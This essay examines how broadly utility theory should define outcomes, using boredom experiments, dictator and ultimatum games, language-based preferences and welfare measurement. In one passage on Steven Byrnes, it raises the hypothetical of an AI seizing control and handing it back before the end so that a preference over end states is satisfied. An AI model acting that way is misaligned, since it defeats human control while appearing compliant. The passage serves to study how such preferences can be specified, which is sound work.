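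In the second experiment, participants sampled all four shocks beforehand, which should have satisfied some of their curiosity. The proportion who shocked themselves fell from 88.6 to 79.7 per cent. Eder and colleagues report this drop as significant, but they appear to have used a test that treats the 88.6 per cent as exact. If the test allows for chance in both groups, a drop at least this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if sampling made no difference. The third experiment gives stronger evidence. One button now did nothing, so anyone who wanted something to do could press that, yet 88 per cent of participants still shocked themselves. In the fourth, some participants were prompted to think pleasant thoughts and others unpleasant ones, and the difference in how many pressed the button could easily have been due to chance.

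The timing also fits curiosity better than boredom, which should take longer to build up. In the third experiment, participants waited 47 seconds on average before first pressing a button, and they pressed most often in the first few minutes. However, in the first three experiments, a row of labelled squares on the screen reminded participants what each button did, which may have made them more curious to try the buttons than participants in the original study were.

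Comparing moods would help separate boredom from curiosity, because bored and sad people have the same button to be curious about. Danckert and Elpidorou cite studies in which participants made to feel bored shocked themselves more often than those made to feel sad. This suggests that boredom contributes, although sadness might also dull curiosity. It would also help to test people watching a good film with the button at hand. If they pressed it as often as people in an empty room, boredom would explain little of the pressing.

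### Is novelty a means or an end?

Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. He counts an activity as novel, roughly, if it teaches someone something she didn't already know, so slightly changing a video game's colours doesn't make it novel. He exempts breathing, which we can't avoid repeating, and very general activities such as thinking, which take a different form each time.

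Evolution may have given us boredom to make us explore, but Yudkowsky holds that we now explore for the sake of exploring. He argues that a rational agent need not get bored, even if it must sometimes try new things in case they turn out better. His example is an imaginary machine that wants only to make paperclips. It would do research as long as research was useful, and then use the best method it knew over and over again.

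Suppose the machine makes 10 paperclips a day. If it spends a day on research instead, it makes none, but has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a method that makes 12 a day. With n days left afterwards, the research adds 0.1 × 2 × n paperclips on average, which is more than the 10 lost only if n is above 50. Suppose the next improvement, to 14 a day, has only a 1 in 100 chance. A day of research then loses 12 paperclips, and the average gain is larger only if more than 600 days remain. As discoveries get harder and time runs out, the machine stops doing research.

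In a comment on the essay, timtyler replied that this result comes from the example, in which the machine stops because it has run out of things worth finding. While most possibilities are unexplored, any efficient searcher will avoid revisiting old ones, and he regards this as the main behavioural sign of boredom. Some searches, such as learning how to spread through a galaxy, would last a very long time. He therefore considers boredom a universal instrumental value. He allows that in people it may be only partly instrumental, but thinks the instrumental part is large, since how quickly people get bored depends on what they are doing and most never tire of food.

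Timtyler seems to be right that the behaviour would be widespread. If the paperclip machine's methods stopped working every few months, it would have to keep looking for new ones indefinitely. Another commenter asked whether this was like saying that an efficient machine gets hungry whenever it needs fuel. Timtyler answered that he meant only the behaviour, and that it didn't matter whether the machine felt anything. His claim is then easier to defend, but it no longer contradicts Yudkowsky's claim about what people want. Yudkowsky can accept that the machine explores as much as is useful and still maintain that people want more novelty than that.

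The film example favours Yudkowsky on this point. The viewer knows how good both films are, so she can't be switching to find a better one. An efficient searcher with a fixed liking for A would watch it every evening. She watches B because A is worth less to her the second time, and that drop is part of her tastes. This doesn't show that she wants novelty as an end, since she may want only enjoyment, which for her requires a change of film.

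It is also unclear whether most people want the kind of novelty Yudkowsky describes. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* objects that plenty of people are happy to win in the same way year after year, and that they want a new car for status, not to learn from it. Others enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times. Someone else replies that these people's lives probably vary more than it seems, and that they would find real repetition unbearable. Another reader proposes a simpler rule than Yudkowsky's two exemptions: we don't get bored with things we do without noticing or as a means to something else. Driving is complicated and repetitive, but it needn't bore someone who is thinking about where she is going.

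The dispute came up again under a later post, *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, which treats boredom as instrumental to other values. A commenter replied that boredom, like friendship and avoiding pain, is instrumental for evolution, but not for learning within a lifetime, where boredom is simply unpleasant and people learn to avoid it. The commenter compared it to fear of heights, which keeps us from falling but which we would have even if we grew up somewhere with nothing to fall from. The other side answered that boredom also helps people during their lives by leading them to useful things to do, and that curiosity is probably partly learned.

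The commenter admits that the claim about innate boredom isn't obviously true. One test is whether boredom stops when it can't be useful. The people in the empty room had agreed to do nothing else for 15 minutes, but on average they found it somewhat boring. If they had adopted boredom only as a way of finding better things to do, they should have been able to drop it until the time was up. However, some of them cheated and found better things to do, so their boredom wasn't entirely useless. A learned habit could also persist as an innate feeling would.

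Even if boredom is innate and unpleasant in itself, the viewer might only want to get rid of the feeling. Suppose a harmless pill would keep film A fresh for her, so that it was worth 10 every evening. Nothing else would change, so she would still notice and enjoy better films. Three evenings of A would then be worth 30, more than the 28 she gets by alternating. If she cares only about how much she enjoys her evenings, she should take the pill. If she refuses it, variety must be worth more than 2 points to her apart from the enjoyment. People might well disagree about whether variety has this separate value. Yudkowsky thinks a future without boredom would lose most of its value, while one of his readers sees no reason to avoid a life of unvarying pleasure once we have met our obligations to others.

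## What each reading does to a model of behaviour

If outcomes can include boredom, pride and a friend's opinion, a theorist can always find something that makes the chosen act look best. Baccelli and Mongin complained that redescribing outcomes can leave a single rule with no cases to apply to. The same can happen to utility theory as a whole, and the recipe in the comments on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* shows how easily this can be done.

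### A utility function for anything

The recipe comes from timtyler, the commenter who called boredom a universal instrumental value. It takes any working model of a person and gives utility 1 to whichever action the model produces and 0 to every other action. The resulting utility function is barely more complex than the model, so he denied that a person's utility function has to be insanely complex.

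Suppose the diner orders lamb on Monday and fish on Tuesday, so lamb gets a 1 for Monday and fish gets a 1 for Tuesday. We can't use this model to predict Wednesday's order, because we don't know which dish gets the 1 until she orders. Other commenters objected to this, saying that with a real utility model we can work out the utilities first and use them to predict the action. The model doesn't explain her choices either, since it gives lamb a 1 on Monday only because she ordered it.

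Timtyler replied that his critics had misread him, and he had a point. If the model he starts with predicts that the diner will order fish whenever her friend orders lamb, the wrapped version does too. But as the post's author pointed out, all the predictions then come from the original model, and the utilities add no information. When the author asked for a case where the wrapping helps, timtyler answered that utility functions let us compare very different agents, such as a person and a machine, and apply general theorems to both.

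That is a reasonable defence of utility functions in general, but it gives little support to these ones. If we wrap the diner and a thermostat, each gets a function that rewards whatever it does, so comparing the functions is the same as comparing the behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns choices among lotteries, and we can't tell from a list of 1s and 0s whether the diner would take a gamble between lamb and fish. Another commenter observed that, on this approach, atoms are agents that want to follow Brownian motion and do it perfectly, or that want to travel in straight lines and do it badly.

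We can roughly measure how much a model rules out by counting the sequences of choices it allows. A diner who chooses between two dishes on ten evenings can produce 1,024 different sequences of orders. The 1-or-0 function allows all of them. A fixed ranking of the dishes, leaving ties aside, allows only two, lamb every time or fish every time. If the ranking may depend on whether her friend has ordered the lamb, there are two kinds of evening and four possible sequences. A second yes-or-no feature, such as whether it is raining, makes four kinds of evening and up to 16 sequences, and a third allows up to 256. With four features, all ten evenings may be of different kinds, and the model can allow all 1,024 sequences again. A model with one extra feature therefore still rules out all but four sequences, but a theorist who can add four features whenever she likes rules out no more than timtyler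 does.

A similar argument has come up in artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. Steven Byrnes, a researcher in the field, separates preferences about the state of the world at some future time from all other preferences, such as those about what happens along the way. He takes up Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and ends up back where she started. She is wasting her money if she cares only about which pizza she eats, but not if she enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. Byrnes would like an AI to prefer that humans remain in control. A ranking of end states can't easily express this, because an AI could seize control and hand it back before the end. Commenters replied that "outcome" can cover both kinds of preference. One pointed out that the future contains records of the past, so a wish about how events unfold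 can also be a wish about what a logbook will contain at the end. Byrnes accepted that some ranking of end states might technically express the preference, but doubted that anyone could write it down. He also noted that an agent with preferences over complete histories could behave in any way at all and still be doing the best it could by its own standards, which is an extreme version of the diner with four features.

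### How a broad model gets its content back

A broad model can still rule out a great deal if the theorist accepts three conditions:

1. She says in advance which feature of the outcome matters, so that she can't pick rain or the day of the week after seeing the orders.
2. She measures that feature separately from the choice she wants to explain.
3. She keeps its weight fixed from one situation to the next. If she thinks the weight changes, she says beforehand what changes it.

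*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews an experiment that comes close to meeting all three. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov asked whether people share money because they care about following rules. They had each participant walk a stick figure across a screen past five traffic lights. Each light turned red as the figure approached and green again after five seconds. The participant could walk through a red light, and each second of waiting cost her money. They used her total waiting time to measure how much rules matter to her.

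They then used this measure in games unrelated to traffic, and found that people who waited longer also gave more to a stranger and contributed more to a common fund. The model subtracts a penalty from a person's earnings when she gives less than the norm requires, and multiplies the penalty by her sensitivity to norms. If waiting times had been unrelated to giving, that would have been evidence against their explanation. They couldn't have got such evidence if they had inferred people's sensitivity to norms from how much they gave.

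An older model in the same review does worse by this standard. In 2000 the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed that a person's utility depends on her own actions, other people's actions and her identity, which includes ideas about how someone like her should behave. Capraro and colleagues find the model consistent with all seven of the experimental patterns they set out to explain, since we only have to assume that identity includes a tendency to follow norms. But we could have explained the opposite results by assuming a different identity. The model rules out results only when the theorist specifies which identities people have and what each one requires.

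### Three models that could fail

*Self-image.* Suppose the student faces the same hard and easy courses as before, and her self-image is worth k√p, where p is her confidence that she has high ability and k is the weight of self-image. We measure p before we mention any test, using bets like those of Mobius and colleagues. If p is 0.6 and she would give up at most 1.5 points to avoid learning her ability, k must be about 20, as in the earlier example.

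With k fixed, we can predict what the same student would do if she were more or less confident. At a p of 0.3 she should give up as much as 3.5 points to avoid the test, and at 0.9 only about half a point. We could test this by randomly giving students easier or harder quizzes to raise or lower their confidence. The model would be wrong if the students made more confident gave up more points to avoid the test than those made less confident. It would also count against the model if students gave up just as many points to avoid a report on a stranger's ability, which has no bearing on p. A theorist could fit the first result by giving less confident students a smaller k, but that would break the third condition.

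*Social image.* James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim proposed in 2009 that people who share money care partly about looking fair. They tested this in a "dictator game", in which one person, the dictator, receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In one version, the experimenters sometimes overrode the dictator's choice and gave the recipient a small fixed amount. Recipients who got that amount couldn't tell whether the dictator or the experimenters had chosen it.

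Suppose 100 dictators have £10 each. Sixty are fair-minded and give £5 whenever they can. The other 40 don't care about fairness, but each would pay £9 to make the recipient certain that they do, and proportionally less for a weaker belief. If nobody interferes and everyone gives £5, a recipient who gets £5 thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the dictator is fair-minded. Giving £5 is therefore worth £5 + 0.6 × £9 = £10.40 to one of the 40. Keeping everything would reveal that she doesn't care about fairness and is worth only £10, so she gives £5.

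Suppose the experimenters override 90 of the 100 choices, 54 by fair-minded dictators and 36 by selfish ones, and give those recipients £1. If the four remaining selfish dictators also give £1, 94 recipients get £1, and about 57 per cent of them (54) have a fair-minded dictator. Giving £1 is then worth 9 + 0.57 × 9, or about 14.2, to a selfish dictator. Giving £5 would make the recipient certain that she is fair, but it is worth only 5 + 9 = 14, so she gives £1 and lets the recipient blame the experimenters.

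The model therefore predicts a cluster of voluntary gifts at exactly the amount the experimenters impose, and Andreoni and Bernheim observed one. If the experimenters changed the amount from £1 to nothing, the cluster should move to nothing. If it stayed at £1, the wish to look fair couldn't explain it. We could run a similar test on the diner. If her friend sees only the plates and knows that the kitchen usually sends out lamb whatever people order, lamb on her plate is weak evidence that she copied, so diners who like lamb should order it more often. Capraro and colleagues find it unclear how to extend Andreoni and Bernheim's formula beyond games like the one it was written for, so a theorist would have to write a new formula for the restaurant.

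*Boredom.* In the film example, the viewer lost 3 points of enjoyment when she saw the same film two evenings running. To make this a claim about boredom, we can ask her to rate her boredom from 0 to 10 halfway through, before we offer her anything else. Suppose she gives a 6 to a film that was worth 10 when fresh, and would leave it only for something worth more than 7. Each point of boredom then lowers her utility by half a point.

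The same rate should apply outside the cinema. If a podcast is worth 9 and she rates her boredom at 4, carrying on is worth 7. She should switch to a radio programme worth 8 and refuse one worth 6. One exception could be a slip, but if she regularly left for worse programmes when her boredom ratings were low, boredom wouldn't be driving her. She might want variety for its own sake, or want to be able to tell people that she has heard everything. If we decided instead that she must have been more bored than she admitted, we would be inferring her boredom from her switching, and "she switched because she was bored" would be true of everyone who switched.

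### What narrow models do well

Narrow models easily meet the second condition, since anyone can count money. They also tend to have few adjustable numbers. A commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* defended ordinary economics on these grounds. It assumes that people respond sensibly to prices, and so predicts that people will buy less of something when its price rises and that a ceiling on rents will cause a shortage of flats. Another commenter called the first prediction trivial and disputed some of the others, including one about minimum wages. But even the trivial prediction rules out some behaviour, which the 1-or-0 function does not.

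A model that reads outcomes narrowly can still allow for unselfish preferences. Capraro and colleagues call a model "outcome-based" if utility depends only on how much money each person ends up with, including other people. The best known is Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model. With two people, a person's utility is their own payment, minus α for each pound more that the other person gets, or minus β for each pound less.

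Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.6, and a dictator has £10. If she keeps everything, her utility is 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4. Each pound she gives away costs her £1 but narrows the gap by £2, which is worth 1.2 to her, so she gives until she and the recipient have £5 each. If β were 0.4, narrowing the gap by £2 would be worth only 0.8, and she would give nothing. On this model a dictator gives half or nothing, unless β is exactly 0.5. Real gifts are more spread out, but they cluster at zero and at half.

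The same two numbers apply when the other person can refuse. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder with an α of 1 who is offered £2 out of £10 gets a utility of 2 − 6 = −4 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so she refuses. She will accept £3.34 but not £3.33. The model therefore explains why people turn down free money and why proposers offer more when they expect a refusal.

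Narrow models can fail too, and economists have rejected some. An earlier model used a single number for how much each person cared about the other's payment, with a negative number for spite. David Levine used the rate of refusals in ultimatum games to estimate how much spite there must be, and then calculated that proposers facing such people should offer a good deal more than they did. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin compared several kinds of preference on data from their own experiments. Pure self-interest explained 68 per cent of the data, dislike of inequality 75 per cent, and a positive concern for both people's payments 97 per cent.

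### Where money isn't enough

The trouble comes when people behave differently in two situations that offer the same money. In 2007 the economist John List gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let the dictators give the recipients up to $5 more. About 70 per cent gave something, and the most common gift was $2.50. List then gave other dictators the extra option of taking $1 from the recipient. Only 20 per cent took the dollar, but the cluster at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing.

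This example has the same structure as the slice of cake, but with money. By the contraction condition, anyone who gives nothing when she could also take a dollar should still give nothing when she can't take one. The payments for giving $2.50 and for giving nothing are the same in both versions, so no utility function over payments can rank giving $2.50 above giving nothing in one version and below it in the other. Changing the decision rule doesn't help, because someone who maximises her worst possible payment, or minimises her regret over money, still compares only payments.

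Other experiments support the same conclusion. Some dictators paid $1 to avoid playing the game, although they could have played, kept everything and been a dollar richer. In another experiment, participants could earn more by lying to someone about which of two options would pay that person better. Many told the truth, and people chose differently between the same payments when no lie was involved. The people who share are not simply confused, either. Among more than 3,500 dictators who had correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most, the average gift was still 30.8 per cent of the money.

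Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber's 2013 model accounts for List's result by adding one feature, the social appropriateness of each act, with a weight that differs from person to person. They measured appropriateness by asking participants to rate each possible act and paying them for guessing the most common rating. Participants rated giving nothing as far less appropriate when the dictator couldn't take than when she could. Given those ratings, a dictator whose weight stays the same can give $2.50 in the version without taking and nothing in the version with it. This is a broad model, and it meets the first two conditions well.

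A model based on what others approve of doesn't account for everyone, though. Capraro and colleagues imagine a vegan choosing between a steak for $5 and a vegan meal for $10. She may buy the vegan meal because she thinks eating meat is wrong, even if she believes most people would consider the steak appropriate. One later model replaces what others approve of with what the person herself thinks is right, and another includes both with separate weights. These changes let the theory account for more people, but they also make it easier to fit results the theorist didn't expect. The review credits several such models with explaining all seven patterns, but often on the assumption that the norm coincides with what people consider moral. Unless researchers have asked the people in the experiment, they are assuming something they should have measured.

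### When the words change the choice

Sometimes the acts and payments stay the same and only the description changes. In one set of experiments, people chose between dividing money equally among three people and a division that was unequal but larger in total. More people chose the larger total when the experimenters labelled it "more generous", and more chose the equal division when they labelled it "more fair". Other researchers found more cooperation when they called a game "the community game" than when they called the same game "the Wall Street game".

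Capraro and colleagues conclude that economics is moving towards "language-based" preferences, in which people assign utility to descriptions of what happens. They regard this as a generalisation of the moral models, since a description can convey how right or wrong an act is and what people believe. It also covers cases with no moral side. Credit card companies, for example, used to prefer that shops advertise a discount for cash rather than a surcharge for cards, although customers pay the same either way. Some effects of wording are less certain. Some studies found that dictators were kinder when the instructions described the choice as taking from the recipient rather than giving, but several others did not.

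This is the broadest form of the broad reading, and it greatly weakens the model. If "200 saved" and "400 die" are different outcomes because the words differ, then treating them differently is never inconsistent. We also lose most of our ability to predict, since any choice can be redescribed and each description can have its own utility. The theory needs a rule that assigns utilities to sentences. Capraro and colleagues suggest borrowing from computational linguistics, where programs estimate how positive or negative a piece of text is. If such a program, or a panel of outsiders, scored "more generous" and "less fair" before anyone played, a theorist could predict that the higher-scoring label would attract more people, and then test that prediction.

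### Economics without mental states

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would object to much of this. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argued that economics is about choices, and that a utility function is a compact description of those choices, not of what goes on in anyone's head. On their view, evidence about feelings or brain activity can't refute an economic model, although further choices can.

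This doesn't commit them to narrow outcomes. Their 2001 model of temptation assigns utility to menus, so someone can prefer a menu without cake to the same menu with cake added. An observer can see which menu she picks without asking how she feels. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic-light experiment should be acceptable for the same reason, since waiting at a light is an observable choice. The objection does apply to the viewer's boredom ratings, and to any model that relies on what people say about their pride or guilt.

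One reply is that such reports can improve predictions. If we know how bored the viewer is before we offer her another programme, we may predict her choice better than we could from her past choices alone, particularly if the choice is new to her. A defender of mindless economics could accept this and treat her boredom rating as one more observable fact, without a theory of boredom. That answer is harder to defend when we want to know what would be good for someone, because two people can make all the same choices and have opposite interests.

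### Norma

*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Köszegi and Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She is selfish and wants all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits it equally. She would most like someone else to make the decision and give her everything.

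We can't discover this by offering Norma a third party who will reliably hand her all the money. If she accepted, she would still have chosen to leave her friend with nothing, and she would feel just as responsible. So she declines and splits the money again. Someone who wanted to do what was best for her and went by her choices would conclude that she likes equal divisions and impose one on her.

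In an earlier draft by Bernheim and colleagues, the utility of a person like this is how much she likes the division she chooses, minus how much less virtuous it is than the most virtuous one available. Suppose Norma likes having everything at 10 and an equal split at 5, and the equal split is 8 points more virtuous. Edith likes having everything at 10 and an equal split at 13, and feels no obligation either way.

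| What happens | Norma | Edith |
|---|---|---|
| She splits the money equally | 5 | 13 |
| She keeps everything | 2 | 10 |
| Someone else splits it equally, and she has no say | 5 | 13 |
| Someone else gives her everything, and she has no say | 10 | 10 |

Both women choose the equal split, and both prefer it by 3 points. They would choose alike however we arranged the decision, because each woman's choice depends only on the sum of liking and virtue. But if someone else decides, Norma would be better off with everything and Edith with half. More generally, adding any amount to a person's utility for facing a particular menu doesn't change her choices from that menu. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, blames such confusions on the word "preference", which he thinks has two senses, one tied to choice and the other to welfare. Norma prefers to share in the choice sense, though in the welfare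 sense she would prefer not to have to.

Economists have tried to get round this difficulty by letting people pay to avoid a decision. If someone is indifferent between $2 for certain and a task that involves a decision and pays $3, economists infer that she would give up $1 to avoid deciding. This works only if opting out doesn't itself produce feelings. Bernheim and colleagues compare the stages of such a choice to choosing a cuisine, then a restaurant and then a dish. If choosing a dish can make someone anxious or proud, there is little reason to think choosing the restaurant can't. They also prove that, under a fairly general model of such feelings, no set of choices can settle the matter. However many stages we observe, we have to assume something about the feelings at the first one, and we can't test that assumption with the same data.

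Participants in Bartling and colleagues' experiment on control gave up money to keep the right to make a decision, but they were exercising control when they did so. A person can't choose to have no autonomy, because making that choice would exercise autonomy. So the price she puts on a decision right may not measure how much worse off she would be if a government took that right away without asking her.

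### Bundles of feelings

Asking people how happy they are would avoid this difficulty, but Bernheim and colleagues think it creates another. In their example, Norman scores 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher numbers are better. If he reports his happiness as 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue. If he reports his satisfaction as 5, he has given fatigue twice the weight of hunger. The weights depend on what he takes the words to mean, and neither set has to match what he cares about.

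Their solution is to treat the feelings themselves as the outcome. It has three steps:

1. Ask people what they feel, or expect to feel, about each option they could choose.
2. Use their choices to estimate how much weight they put on each feeling.
3. Ask what they feel when someone else decides for them, and apply the same weights.

Suppose Norma rates each feeling from 0 to 1. She reports financial satisfaction of 1 and guilt of 1 if she keeps everything, and financial satisfaction of 0.5 and no guilt if she shares. From enough choices like this, we might estimate weights of 10 for financial satisfaction and −8 for guilt, which make keeping everything worth 2 and sharing worth 5. When someone else gives her all the money, she reports full satisfaction and no guilt, so the same weights make that worth 10. We can distinguish her from Edith by her reports of guilt, but not by her choices.

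The researchers tried this online with 2,740 people. In some rounds they divided money themselves, in others a computer did it for them, and about half also had rounds in which they could quietly opt out. After each round they rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, happiness, overall satisfaction, and sense of fairness and of unfairness. How many people shared depended heavily on the terms. Only 32 per cent took the fairer option when the choice was between $2 for themselves with $0.50 for their partner and $4 for themselves with nothing for their partner, but 83 per cent did when it was between $2 each and $2.50 for themselves alone.

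Participants were better off with any given division when the computer imposed it, without mentioning an alternative, than when they chose it themselves. The difference was larger for the less equal divisions. Their choices therefore exaggerated how much they would like a fair division that someone else had picked. In some cases they chose the fair division even though they would have been better off with the unfair one if someone else had picked it. Just knowing that they could have had more money also made them worse off. Adding ratings of the other feelings to those of happiness and satisfaction improved predictions of what people chose.

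By the standards of the three conditions, this is a respectable broad model. The researchers chose the feelings beforehand, from earlier work on why people share. They asked about them separately, though usually just after the choice, when people may want to justify what they have done. As a check, they had a smaller group give the ratings first, and they report no sign of a problem. They also report that the weights estimated when people divided money held up when people could opt out. If the weights had shifted, the researchers couldn't have used them to judge the computer's decisions. The evidence covers only small sums and one kind of decision, so guilt about a few dollars may be a poor guide to how people feel about a pension or an operation. In separate surveys, people said that unpleasant feelings led them to put off decisions about their money, health and careers, and that even setting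 time aside for those decisions brought on similar feelings.

The method also assumes that what a person basically wants is always some state of her own mind. Many people would reject this claim, and Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious, mentioning Nozick's experience machine. The woman who takes Pill A to save her dying friend wants something that ratings of her later feelings can't capture. Similarly, the method can account for the diner's belief that her friend admires her independence, but not for what the friend actually thinks. If the friend privately considers her a copycat and never shows it, the diner's evening gets the same rating as if the admiration were real.
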